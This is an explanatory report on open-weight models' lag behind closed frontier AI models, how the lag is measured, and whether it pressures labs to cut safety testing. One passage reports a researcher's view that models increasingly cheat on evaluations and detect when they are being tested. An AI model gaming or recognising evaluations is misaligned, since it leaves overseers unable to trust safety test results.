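# Open-source replication lag and the pressure to speed up frontier AI development

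## What is replication lag, and why might it push AI companies to hurry?

Replication lag is the time between the first closed AI model to reach a given level of capability and the first open-weight model to reach it. People can use a closed model only through its developer's own products or programming interface, while anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The companies that pay for them hope to earn the money back by selling access. When the lag is short, they have little time to do so before a rival offers something similar, often for less. Many people in the industry fear that this makes the leading companies hurry at the expense of safety work, though there is also a decent argument that it has the opposite effect.

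### What "open" means

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at a given date, so a model loses the label as better ones appear. GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps an index that combines many benchmark tests into one scale. GPT-4 scores 126 on it, while gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for free in August 2025, scores 141.

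In that case, OpenAI gave away the weights, the numbers that make up most of a language model. There can be trillions of them, and training adjusts them little by little until the model predicts text well. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, compares them to dials. Once the weights are released, the developer cannot take them back, and anyone with enough hardware can run the model in private, train it further or remove its refusals of dangerous requests.

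Journalists and politicians often call such models "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object in *Beyond the Binary* that the phrase overstates how much outsiders can see. Strictly, an open-source model comes with its training data and code, so that other people can study how it was made and rebuild it from scratch. Few well-known models qualify. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds fully open models, includes OLMo and Pythia in this class and lists Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi as open-weight only. The weights matter most to the leaders' business, because a hosting company can sell access to Kimi without its training data. Licences matter a little more than training data does. DeepSeek's licence allows nearly any use, whereas Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, wants a separate agreement with companies that sell access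 to its Kimi K3 model and pass $20 million in revenue.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, explained to Krywko why a business might give away an expensive model. Moonshot still sells subscriptions and access through its own interface, but it is short of chips. Three days after unveiling K3, it stopped taking new subscribers because demand had outrun its computing capacity. Once the weights are public, other companies' data centres can serve the customers that Moonshot cannot. Somebody still has to pay for those data centres, so using the model is not free. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that K3's successor, launched in October 2026, cost as much per word as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

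### Replication, distillation and how to time a lag

Replication here means matching an earlier model's capability by any method, with or without copying its design or seeing its data. Often a follower only needs to know that something works. In February 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, and a day later the company Hugging Face published an open imitation. Zemlin (2025), who runs the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, recounts this enthusiastically in *We Have No Moat* but concedes that the imitation was close but not yet comparable. Followers also save time by improving a model that already exists. Shayne Longpre, a researcher interviewed by Fast Company Middle East, described companies adding new rounds of fine-tuning, more reasoning time or a longer memory for text to a finished model, which is much quicker than training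 a new one.

Distillation is a narrower term for training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". An early case was Vicuna, a chatbot that university researchers trained in March 2023 for about $300, partly on conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. OpenAI has since told American lawmakers that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, built competing systems from the outputs of American models. A distilled model may still be weaker than its teacher, and developers can also catch up with a leading model by other methods.

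Measuring the lag requires a judgement about how close an open model must come to count as having caught up. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, gave GPT-4o an average score of 95.5 across four benchmarks and V3 an average of 94.1. If those scores are close enough to count as a match, the lag is a little over seven months, but if V3 had to equal GPT-4o's score, it never caught up. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as level once the closed one is no longer significantly better. This gives an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, or six months if the open model must score strictly higher.

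The measured lag also depends on the starting date. *Moonshot's Red Queen*, a July 2026 essay on what K3 meant for the leading companies, provides the dates for an example. Anthropic finished the main training run for its Mythos model in February 2026, announced a restricted preview in April and released the related Fable 5 to the public in June. K3 appeared in mid-July. It trailed Fable 5 on Moonshot's own benchmarks, but someone who treated the two as equals could report a lag of five months from the end of the training run, three months from the preview or a few weeks from the public release.

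Lag also differs from the score gap, which is the difference in benchmark points between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on a given day. If the frontier rises by two points a month and followers are four months behind, the gap is about eight points. If progress then doubles to four points a month and the lag falls to three months, the gap grows to about twelve points. Whether open models are "catching up" or "falling behind" can therefore depend on which measure is used.

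### The worry as a chain

The fear that a short lag endangers safety consists of four claims:

1. Followers match a leader's model within months.
2. This takes revenue or investors away from the leader.
3. The leader responds by releasing its next model sooner.
4. Releasing sooner reduces safety effort, meaning the time, staff, computing power and forgone sales that a developer gives to testing, safeguards, security and alignment research.

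Each of these claims can be true even if the next is false, but people who repeat the worry tend to give evidence for the first and assume the rest.

Customers may stay with the leader even if a follower matches its model on benchmarks. *Moonshot's Red Queen* describes K3 as slow, almost as expensive as OpenAI's best model at the time and weaker at hard reasoning. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI also sell products built around their models, such as the programming tool Claude Code. But Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that most corporate work does not need the smartest model, and quotes an investor who expects open models to handle 95 percent of business queries eventually. Investors could also leave before customers do, because a company's valuation depends on what people think frontier AI will earn, and a cheap rival can lower those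 expectations without winning any contracts.

If the leader loses revenue, it might hurry, but it might equally cut its prices, move into products that are harder to copy, or ask governments for protection. It might even slow down, because it can afford fewer chips. The claim that lost revenue will lead a company to release models sooner therefore needs its own support.

If the next model does come out early, whether safety effort falls depends on how the company saved time. Effort stays the same if the company ran its tests in parallel, hired more testers or shortened an idle wait before launch. But the same effort may make less difference to safety than it used to. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn to notice when they are being evaluated. If so,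 testers learn less from a week of testing in 2026 than they did in 2024.

A rushed release with too little testing also isn't reliable evidence that open-source replication pushed a leading AI company to hurry. The company may be racing another leader with a closed model, in which case it would have rushed even if nobody had ever published any weights.

A short replication lag could also hurry a release more directly, even at a company under no financial pressure. Anthropic held Mythos back from general release in the spring of 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and shared it first with companies that maintain critical software. *Moonshot's Red Queen* accepts that restricting the model for a couple of months made sense while open models were at least six months behind. But it argues that if a similar capability will be public in two months anyway,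 holding the model back may mostly deprive defenders of it.

Fast copying could also slow companies down. If rivals soon copy any advantage, being first is worth less, so a company has less reason to invest in getting there early. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models an idealised case in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, so none can get ahead. The laboratories then slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Real releases fall short of this ideal because they come late and leave much secret.

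### Cheap, fast and safe

Anyone running a frontier AI project wants to reach a given capability soon and with little money, computing power and staff time. They also want the project to be safe, which requires enough safety effort that the model neither does serious harm nor helps others do it. Speed and resource use are fairly easy to measure afterward, but safety is hard to measure at all, so people often count effort instead, such as weeks of testing or the share of computing power that goes to safety research.

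Some writers assume that these aims conflict. Gan, for instance, divides a company's computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. The shares add up to one, so a larger share for one use leaves less for the others. A real developer can also buy more chips, or find a safety method that makes the model more useful to customers. How often that happens is an empirical question.

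### Where the worry came from

The idea that the leading companies have no lasting advantage reached the public through a leaked Google memo titled "We Have No Moat". Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google whom Fortune (2023) named as the author, circulated it internally in early April 2023. Investors use "moat", a term associated with Warren Buffett, to mean whatever protects a company's profits from competitors. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, after someone had shared it on a public chat server. They stressed that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it.

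Sernau's evidence came from about six weeks of events. Meta had released a language model called LLaMA to researchers, and on 3 March its weights leaked. By 12 March a hobbyist had it running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. A day later Stanford researchers released a version that followed instructions, and an outside programmer showed how to do this training within hours on one consumer graphics card. Another model, Vicuna, followed on 19 March. In early April a Berkeley group released Koala, which was trained for about $100. When people compared its answers with ChatGPT's, they preferred Koala's or had no preference more than half the time. The $100 did not include what Meta had spent on LLaMA.

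Sernau wrote that open-source developers "are lapping us". He expected customers to refuse to pay for a restricted model once a free one was about as good, and he thought Google could not keep secrets while its researchers kept leaving for competitors. He made the first two claims in the chain forcefully but did not make the other two. He advised Google to publish the weights of some small models, work with outside developers and rely less on giant models, which he thought slowed the company down. He did not predict that Google would rush out its best models with less testing, and other people added that safety worry later.

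The memo was premature as a forecast. Sernau thought the best open models were already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT. But in a later comparison by SemiAnalysis, Meta's Llama 2, released that July, scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's model of that generation. Open-weight developers did not close that gap until July 2024, with the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

The argument revived in January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. Technology shares fell sharply, and Zemlin borrowed the memo's title for an article declaring that Sernau had been right. According to Özcan and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic regained a clear lead within months, but DeepSeek then updated R1 and came close again.

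On 17 July 2026, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) presents as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, as Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*. Investors compared the launch to the "DeepSeek moment" of the year before, according to *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026).

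The table lists the main open-weight releases, with dates mostly from Lambert's timeline.

| Date | Model | Developer | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | Weights leaked in March; starting point for most of the models in Sernau's memo |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | Far below GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| December 2023 | Mixtral | Mistral AI | Moved towards GPT-4's level, but newer OpenAI models pulled ahead |
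| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Meta | Closed the gap to GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | Nearly level with GPT-4o |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | Comparable to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI | OpenAI's first open-weight language models since 2019 |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Versions 5.2 and 5.3 followed in June and August |
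| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Generally ahead of GPT-5.5 and behind Claude Fable 5 on Moonshot's own benchmarks |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on one independent index at its October launch |

Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October and had released the weights by 5 November, when TechNode published *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The index in the last row comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which scored K3.1 Pro at 55 points and Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison remarked that no open-weight model had ever ranked so high relative to the frontier.

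## How far behind are open-weight models?

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, according to one general index. Other estimates from 2026 range from about two to ten months, mostly because people use different tests and different rules for deciding when an open model has caught up.

### How to compute a lag

One way to measure how far behind an open model is at release is to find the first closed model that scored at least as high on some scale and count the days between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for the main open releases since 2024, using the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, scores 337 on the index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September,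 so K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release.

By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed and nobody had published a better open model. The lag grows by one day every day and drops when a better open model comes out. Measuring only on release days, when the lag is at its low points, therefore gives a shorter lag than averaging over every day.

Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, came out on 1 December with a score of 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. K3.1 Pro was already ahead of Ergo, so Ergo did not advance the open-weight frontier, but its score can be used to measure the lag for American open-weight developers separately. They were about three months behind Chinese developers.

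On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index at 368, 31 points ahead of K3.1 Pro. The closed frontier had risen by roughly 14 points over the summer, in the twelve weeks between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and by about 31 in the next three months. If it had continued at its summer pace, K3.1 Pro would have been the same number of days behind but only about half as many points.

All of these lags also measure only how long open developers took to reach Fable 5.1's level, and nobody can yet tell how long they will take to reach Fable 5.2's.

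### Estimates of the general lag

Epoch AI published its first estimate of the open-weight lag using its Capabilities Index (ECI) in October 2025. For each score that both closed and open models had passed, it measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach it. From January 2023 onward, the lag averaged 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.3. Epoch reported this as "around 3 months". The gap between the best closed and best open scores at the same date averaged 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14.

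Epoch AI used a different method for its May 2026 estimate of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average score gap was 8 points, with an interval from 7 to 11. Epoch describes the newer lag as slightly larger than the older one, but this is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind, because the older interval easily includes four months and the two methods differ.

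To decide what counts as "significantly better", Epoch redraws its benchmark scores at random many times and recomputes the index each time. An open model counts as level if it beats the closed one in at least 5 percent of the redraws. The rule is generous, because a model that loses 94 times out of 100 still counts as having caught up. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, about twice the reported lag. Much of the difference comes from counting near-ties as matches, which the stricter six-month figure does not do.

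Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) takes a different route to a similar answer. The evaluation group METR measures the length of task that a model can finish half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Mozilla fitted growth curves to METR's data and found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could. The closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months, so the lag is the time they needed to grow by a factor of 1.74:

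lag = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, describes its own computation as a simplified version of METR's.

SemiAnalysis objects to measuring the whole history on a single scale, because a benchmark is useful for only a year or two before models score too high for it to separate them. Its analysts divided the history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and gave each its own tests. Within an era, they timed how long open-weight developers took to match the closed model that began it. For reasoning, this took 8.5 months, from OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated DeepSeek R1 in May 2025. For agents, it took 4.8 months, from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

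Three eras are very few points for a trend, and the last one depends on the choice of starting model. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the agent tests, but SemiAnalysis starts the era with Opus because people found it more reliable. Open developers took six months to pass GPT-5.2, so if the era started there, the lag would still have fallen from 8.5 months, but not by half.

### Why the estimates differ

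The effect of the choice of measure is clearest when the open model is held fixed. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several groups measured it within weeks. yaroslavvb (2026) used the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's better-known scale, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) covered software, science, mathematics and hacking in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

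| Measure of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Agent benchmarks (SemiAnalysis) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| All subjects combined (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
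| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Nearly 7 months |

So the same model was between three and seven months behind, and none of these groups made an obvious mistake.

The measured lag behind OpenAI's o1-preview also depends on the test. On Raschka's index, the original DeepSeek R1 caught up with o1-preview in 130 days. On SemiAnalysis's reasoning tests, the original R1 fell 12.1 points short, and the gap closed only with the May update. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, and concluded in the summer of 2025 that no open model had caught up with o1-preview after eleven months.

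An average can also hide opposite trends in different skills. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, computed lags on 18 benchmarks and found that the coding lag had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others had grown moderately. Mozilla lists similar contrasts, mostly from tests that vendors ran themselves. Kimi K3 came within half a point of OpenAI's best model on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. But on a test of finding several facts in a text of a million tokens (roughly, word fragments), DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 41 percent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent. A company that wants cheap programming help and a law firm with enormous case files therefore face quite different lags.

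Visual reasoning is another area where open models trail by more than the average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a digest of the group's studies, reports a lag of about seven months on questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. It also reports that models small enough to run at home on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. This lag is much longer than the headline figure because the strongest open models need far more hardware.

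### Public and private tests

Anyone can read a public benchmark's questions, so a developer can train on them by accident or build practice tasks that closely resemble them. The owner of a private benchmark keeps the questions secret. If open developers prepare more heavily for public tests than closed developers do, open models will appear closer to the frontier on those tests than they really are.

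Researchers found in 2026 that open models were roughly four to six months behind closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. They set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each threshold. This gave about 110 usable lags.

Some of that difference may come from flaws in the private tests. Their owners often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions from the developers, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. Closed-model developers have also had some access to supposedly private tests. OpenAI, for example, has had access to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Both problems would make the lag look longer than it is.

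CAISI avoided the hosting problem in its work on GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running the model on its own servers. It first checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published results on two tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75.3 percent and GPT-5.5 at 81.0, a gap of about six points. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 got 41.7 and GPT-5.5 got 78.0, a gap of about 36 points.

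That comparison somewhat overstates the support for the theory. A harder test widens the gaps between models whether or not anyone has trained for the easier one, and with Claude Opus 4.8 in place of GPT-5.5, the gap grows only from 12 points to 19. The mismatch between Z.ai's claim and CAISI's result is better evidence. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI, using its own uncontaminated test, found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

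The lag in everyday work could be longer still, since private benchmarks also favour neat tasks that a computer can mark. Nobody has measured this well, and the best evidence is anecdotal. SemiAnalysis's analysts still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on the firm's agent tests. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better tools for the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

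### The lag in hacking skills

Governments watch this lag closely because it is roughly how long defenders have to fix their software before anyone can download a model that is as good at attacking it as current frontier models.

In July 2026, AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, and on a set of simulated computer networks that a model must break into without help. Models had five attempts at each short task. The attack on the main network takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the network attacks. AISI puts less weight on the second figure because it has only a few such networks. It also cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of what it was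 doing during a long task.

In AISI's unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind, so their developers seemed to be catching up.

Epoch AI measured a longer lag in October. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was the top open model on a version of the ECI built from hacking tests, and that it matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a comparison with closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests that Epoch counted back from October. Counting from Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August would shorten the lag by about two months.

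The lag was shorter for one important skill, building cyberattacks. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model that could build a sophisticated attack from start to finish by itself. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had restricted its own model because of these abilities, so they had some interest in the finding. But Epoch AI separately reached a compatible result. In its test, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each, before users would have received the fixes.

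AISI has since built three new simulated networks with stronger defences. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matches Mythos 5, a closed model from June, about five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held since July. This is still a significant change for defenders, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large jumps in the spring, and AISI had warned in July that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat them.

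### How uncertain is a single lag?

A small error in a model's score can cause a large error in its estimated lag, because several closed models often score within a few points of each other. For example, Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, an ECI score of 151.6, with an uncertainty interval from 148.4 to 159.3. The table applies the strict rule, under which a closed model must score at least as high, to the estimate and to both ends of the interval.

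| Score for Kimi K2.6 | First closed model to reach it | Release date | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148.4 (low end) | GPT-5, at 150.0 | 7 August 2025 | 256 days |
| 151.6 (estimate) | Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5 | 18 November 2025 | 153 days |
| 159.3 (high end) | None before K2.6; GPT-5.5 Pro, at 159.4, came three days later | 23 April 2026 | No lag |

The table's estimates for K2.6 range from eight months behind to briefly the best model in the world, but the top of that range is not a serious possibility. The table raises K2.6's score and leaves every other model's unchanged, even though the errors are correlated. If Epoch's mix of benchmarks understates K2.6's ability, it probably also understates the ability of the closed models tested on the same benchmarks.

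The intervals suggest this, since their upper ends lie about the same distance above each model's estimate (7.7 points for K2.6, 7.9 for Gemini 3 Pro and 7.7 for GPT-5.4 Pro). If all three moved up together, K2.6 would still be behind GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out in March. This is why Epoch compares models within each redraw of the data instead of just checking whether their intervals overlap. The uncertainty about K2.6's lag is smaller than the table implies, but it could easily still be months.

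### The trend since GPT-4

Open developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V2 as matching it after about 14 months, with a score of 125 to GPT-4's 126. On WeirdML, the first open model to match GPT-4 was Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024.

By then the gap on the ECI had almost closed. Epoch rated Llama 3.1 on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was a month old and the best closed model at the time. The gap stayed small until September, when OpenAI's o1 models widened it again. On Raschka's index, the lag at release shows no steady trend across four models. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro.

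Other measurements also differ on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and then grew, on both public and private tests. But on the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb finds the widest lag, 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and the narrowest, 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. This may be because the index scores old models on today's hard tests. yaroslavvb warns that models from 2023 score so low on these tests that their ranking is unreliable, and some of that noise may also affect models from 2024.

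There is therefore good evidence that the lag fell from over a year to several months by mid-2024. Claims that it has steadily risen or fallen since then depend heavily on the benchmark.

Meanwhile, the frontier has sped up. The best ECI score rose by about 8 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, reaching 159 in late April 2026. It then rose by about 15 points in under seven months, to the 174 that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* for Fable 5.2 in November. A four-month lag therefore now means a gap of about 9 points, up from about 4. The gap also changes with each release. Mozilla put it at 5 points on 1 September, soon after Kimi K3 was released, and remarked that it resets with every cycle.

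The date given by one forecast of the trend has already passed. In June 2026 Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, examined a popular graph of the lag on the Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the points reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin made this projection the headline of a half-joking post that advised readers to cash in their pensions and move to a remote island.

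On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. This is an imperfect test of the forecast because Raschka used the Progress Index rather than the Intelligence Index. The Intelligence Index's tests change between versions, so long-term trends are hard to track on it. But zero lag would require an open model to at least match every closed one, and K3.1 Pro trailed Claude Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index too when it launched in October.

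Dborin had expected the trend not to hold. The average lag across all 18 benchmarks was almost flat, at just under five months, and much of the fall on the headline index came from coding. More generally, a follower can close a gap by learning from the leader, but this stops working once nobody is ahead, so a lag that has shrunk for two years may stop shrinking before it reaches zero. Extrapolating Mozilla's growth curves would be the same mistake. The task length of open models was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models, so open models would catch up in about eleven months if both rates held.

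### The internal frontier

Every lag so far starts on the day when a company released or announced a closed model, but the company had the model earlier. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release, and puts the delay between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5 at about 114 days. Open developers also hold on to a finished model for a while, so the distance between the two in the laboratory is:

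internal lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

DeepSeek V2 came out 14 months after GPT-4 was released and about 21 months after GPT-4 finished training. Amazon's Ergo came out 175 days after Fable 5 was released and 289 days after Mythos finished training. The 21 months and 289 days include however long DeepSeek and Amazon waited to release their own models, so the gaps between the ends of training are shorter by that amount.

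The leader's delay is probably the larger of the two. SemiAnalysis considers the objection that recent lags look short only because Anthropic and OpenAI spend longer on safety testing than Moonshot and Z.ai do. It replies that such delays are not new and that GPT-4's was longer than Fable 5's. This is a fair reply to the claim that testing explains the downward trend in lags, but published lags still understate how far ahead the leaders are.

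The formula also leaves out models that a company never releases. Epoch AI can only score models with enough public results, and it notes that leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public can use.

As a result, the measured lag can shrink without any follower getting faster. If Anthropic had held Fable 5.1 back for another 30 days, and no other closed model had reached 337 points in the meantime, K3.1 Pro's measured lag would have been 34 days instead of 64.

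## How do followers catch up for so much less money?

Moonshot probably trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, and the two models score about the same. Followers save money because they know in advance what works, use published methods and models, hire experienced people, benefit from better algorithms and chips, and train on the outputs of stronger models. Nobody knows exactly how much each of these contributes, but there are rough estimates for some.

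### Comparing training compute

Researchers measure the computing power used to train a model by counting operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Epoch AI publishes estimates of this count next to its index scores.

| Model | Release | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Epoch's confidence | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | Likely | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 33 | Likely | 142 |
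| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | Speculative | 147 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 | Confident | 141 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | Speculative | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | Likely | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | Likely | 148 |

GPT-5's estimated compute is 11 times K2.5's, and the uncertainty intervals of their scores overlap. The weak point in this comparison is the GPT-5 estimate, which Epoch labels speculative. But even if OpenAI used only a third of the estimated compute, Moonshot would have needed about a quarter as much as OpenAI.

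Copying a rival can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI itself trained gpt-oss-120b with less compute than Moonshot used for K2.5, and with under a quarter of what GPT-4, a weaker model, took. Training had become more efficient by 2025, although OpenAI could also draw on its own stronger models. Some expensive models are also inefficient. xAI may have used 86 times as much compute for Grok 4 as Moonshot used for K2.5, yet Grok 4 scored slightly lower.

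### What the $5.6 million left out

The most famous figure for cheap training comes from DeepSeek, which put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The calculation is short:

2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip, and the $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, and the main stage of training took just under two months. The number of hours is believable, because a general formula in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours from V3's size and the amount of text it learned from.

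However, DeepSeek states that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial experiments, which can cost more than the run itself. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. The figure also excludes salaries. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's pay at DeepSeek at $100,000 to $200,000 a year, so a hundred such people would cost more per year than V3's final run. Failed runs often add to the cost as well, though DeepSeek reports that it never had to restart V3's main run from an earlier point.

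The figure also seems to leave out the cost of making the R1 model that helped train V3 to reason. DeepSeek counts only 5,000 GPU-hours, or about $10,000, for the last stage of V3's training, when it used this model. That amount could hardly cover making the R1 model as well. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites an estimate of $294,000 for one stage of the published R1's training.

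The best available figure for the cost of a whole project is a rough guess. In Interconnects' *The American DeepSeek Project*, Nathan Lambert estimated in 2025 that a fully open model of V3's size would cost $100 million to $500 million over two years, mostly for computing power. That is 18 to 90 times the cost of V3's final training run, although Lambert's estimate was for an American project that would also publish its data and code.

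The $5.6 million should therefore be compared with the cost of other final runs, not with everything an American company spends on AI. Taboga quotes Stanford AI Index estimates of $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Llama 3.1 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. These figures still exaggerate DeepSeek's advantage over Meta. They make Llama 3.1 30 times as expensive as V3, but it took only 11 times as many GPU-hours (30.84 million, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025)). The rest of the difference comes from pricing Llama's GPU-hours at about $5.50 each and V3's at $2.

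### Knowing what works

A follower knows the leader's result is possible, so it can put all its effort into an approach that might otherwise have been a dead end. Epoch AI gives the example of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicted protein shapes far better than earlier programs. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew the general outline of AlphaFold 2 but not its details had built a rival, RoseTTAFold. The team used perhaps half as much compute and scored 80 percent on a standard test, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90 percent.

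Reasoning models spread in a similar way. After OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, several companies produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1 and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. According to a secondhand account, Anthropic reproduced the idea within two weeks of the announcement.

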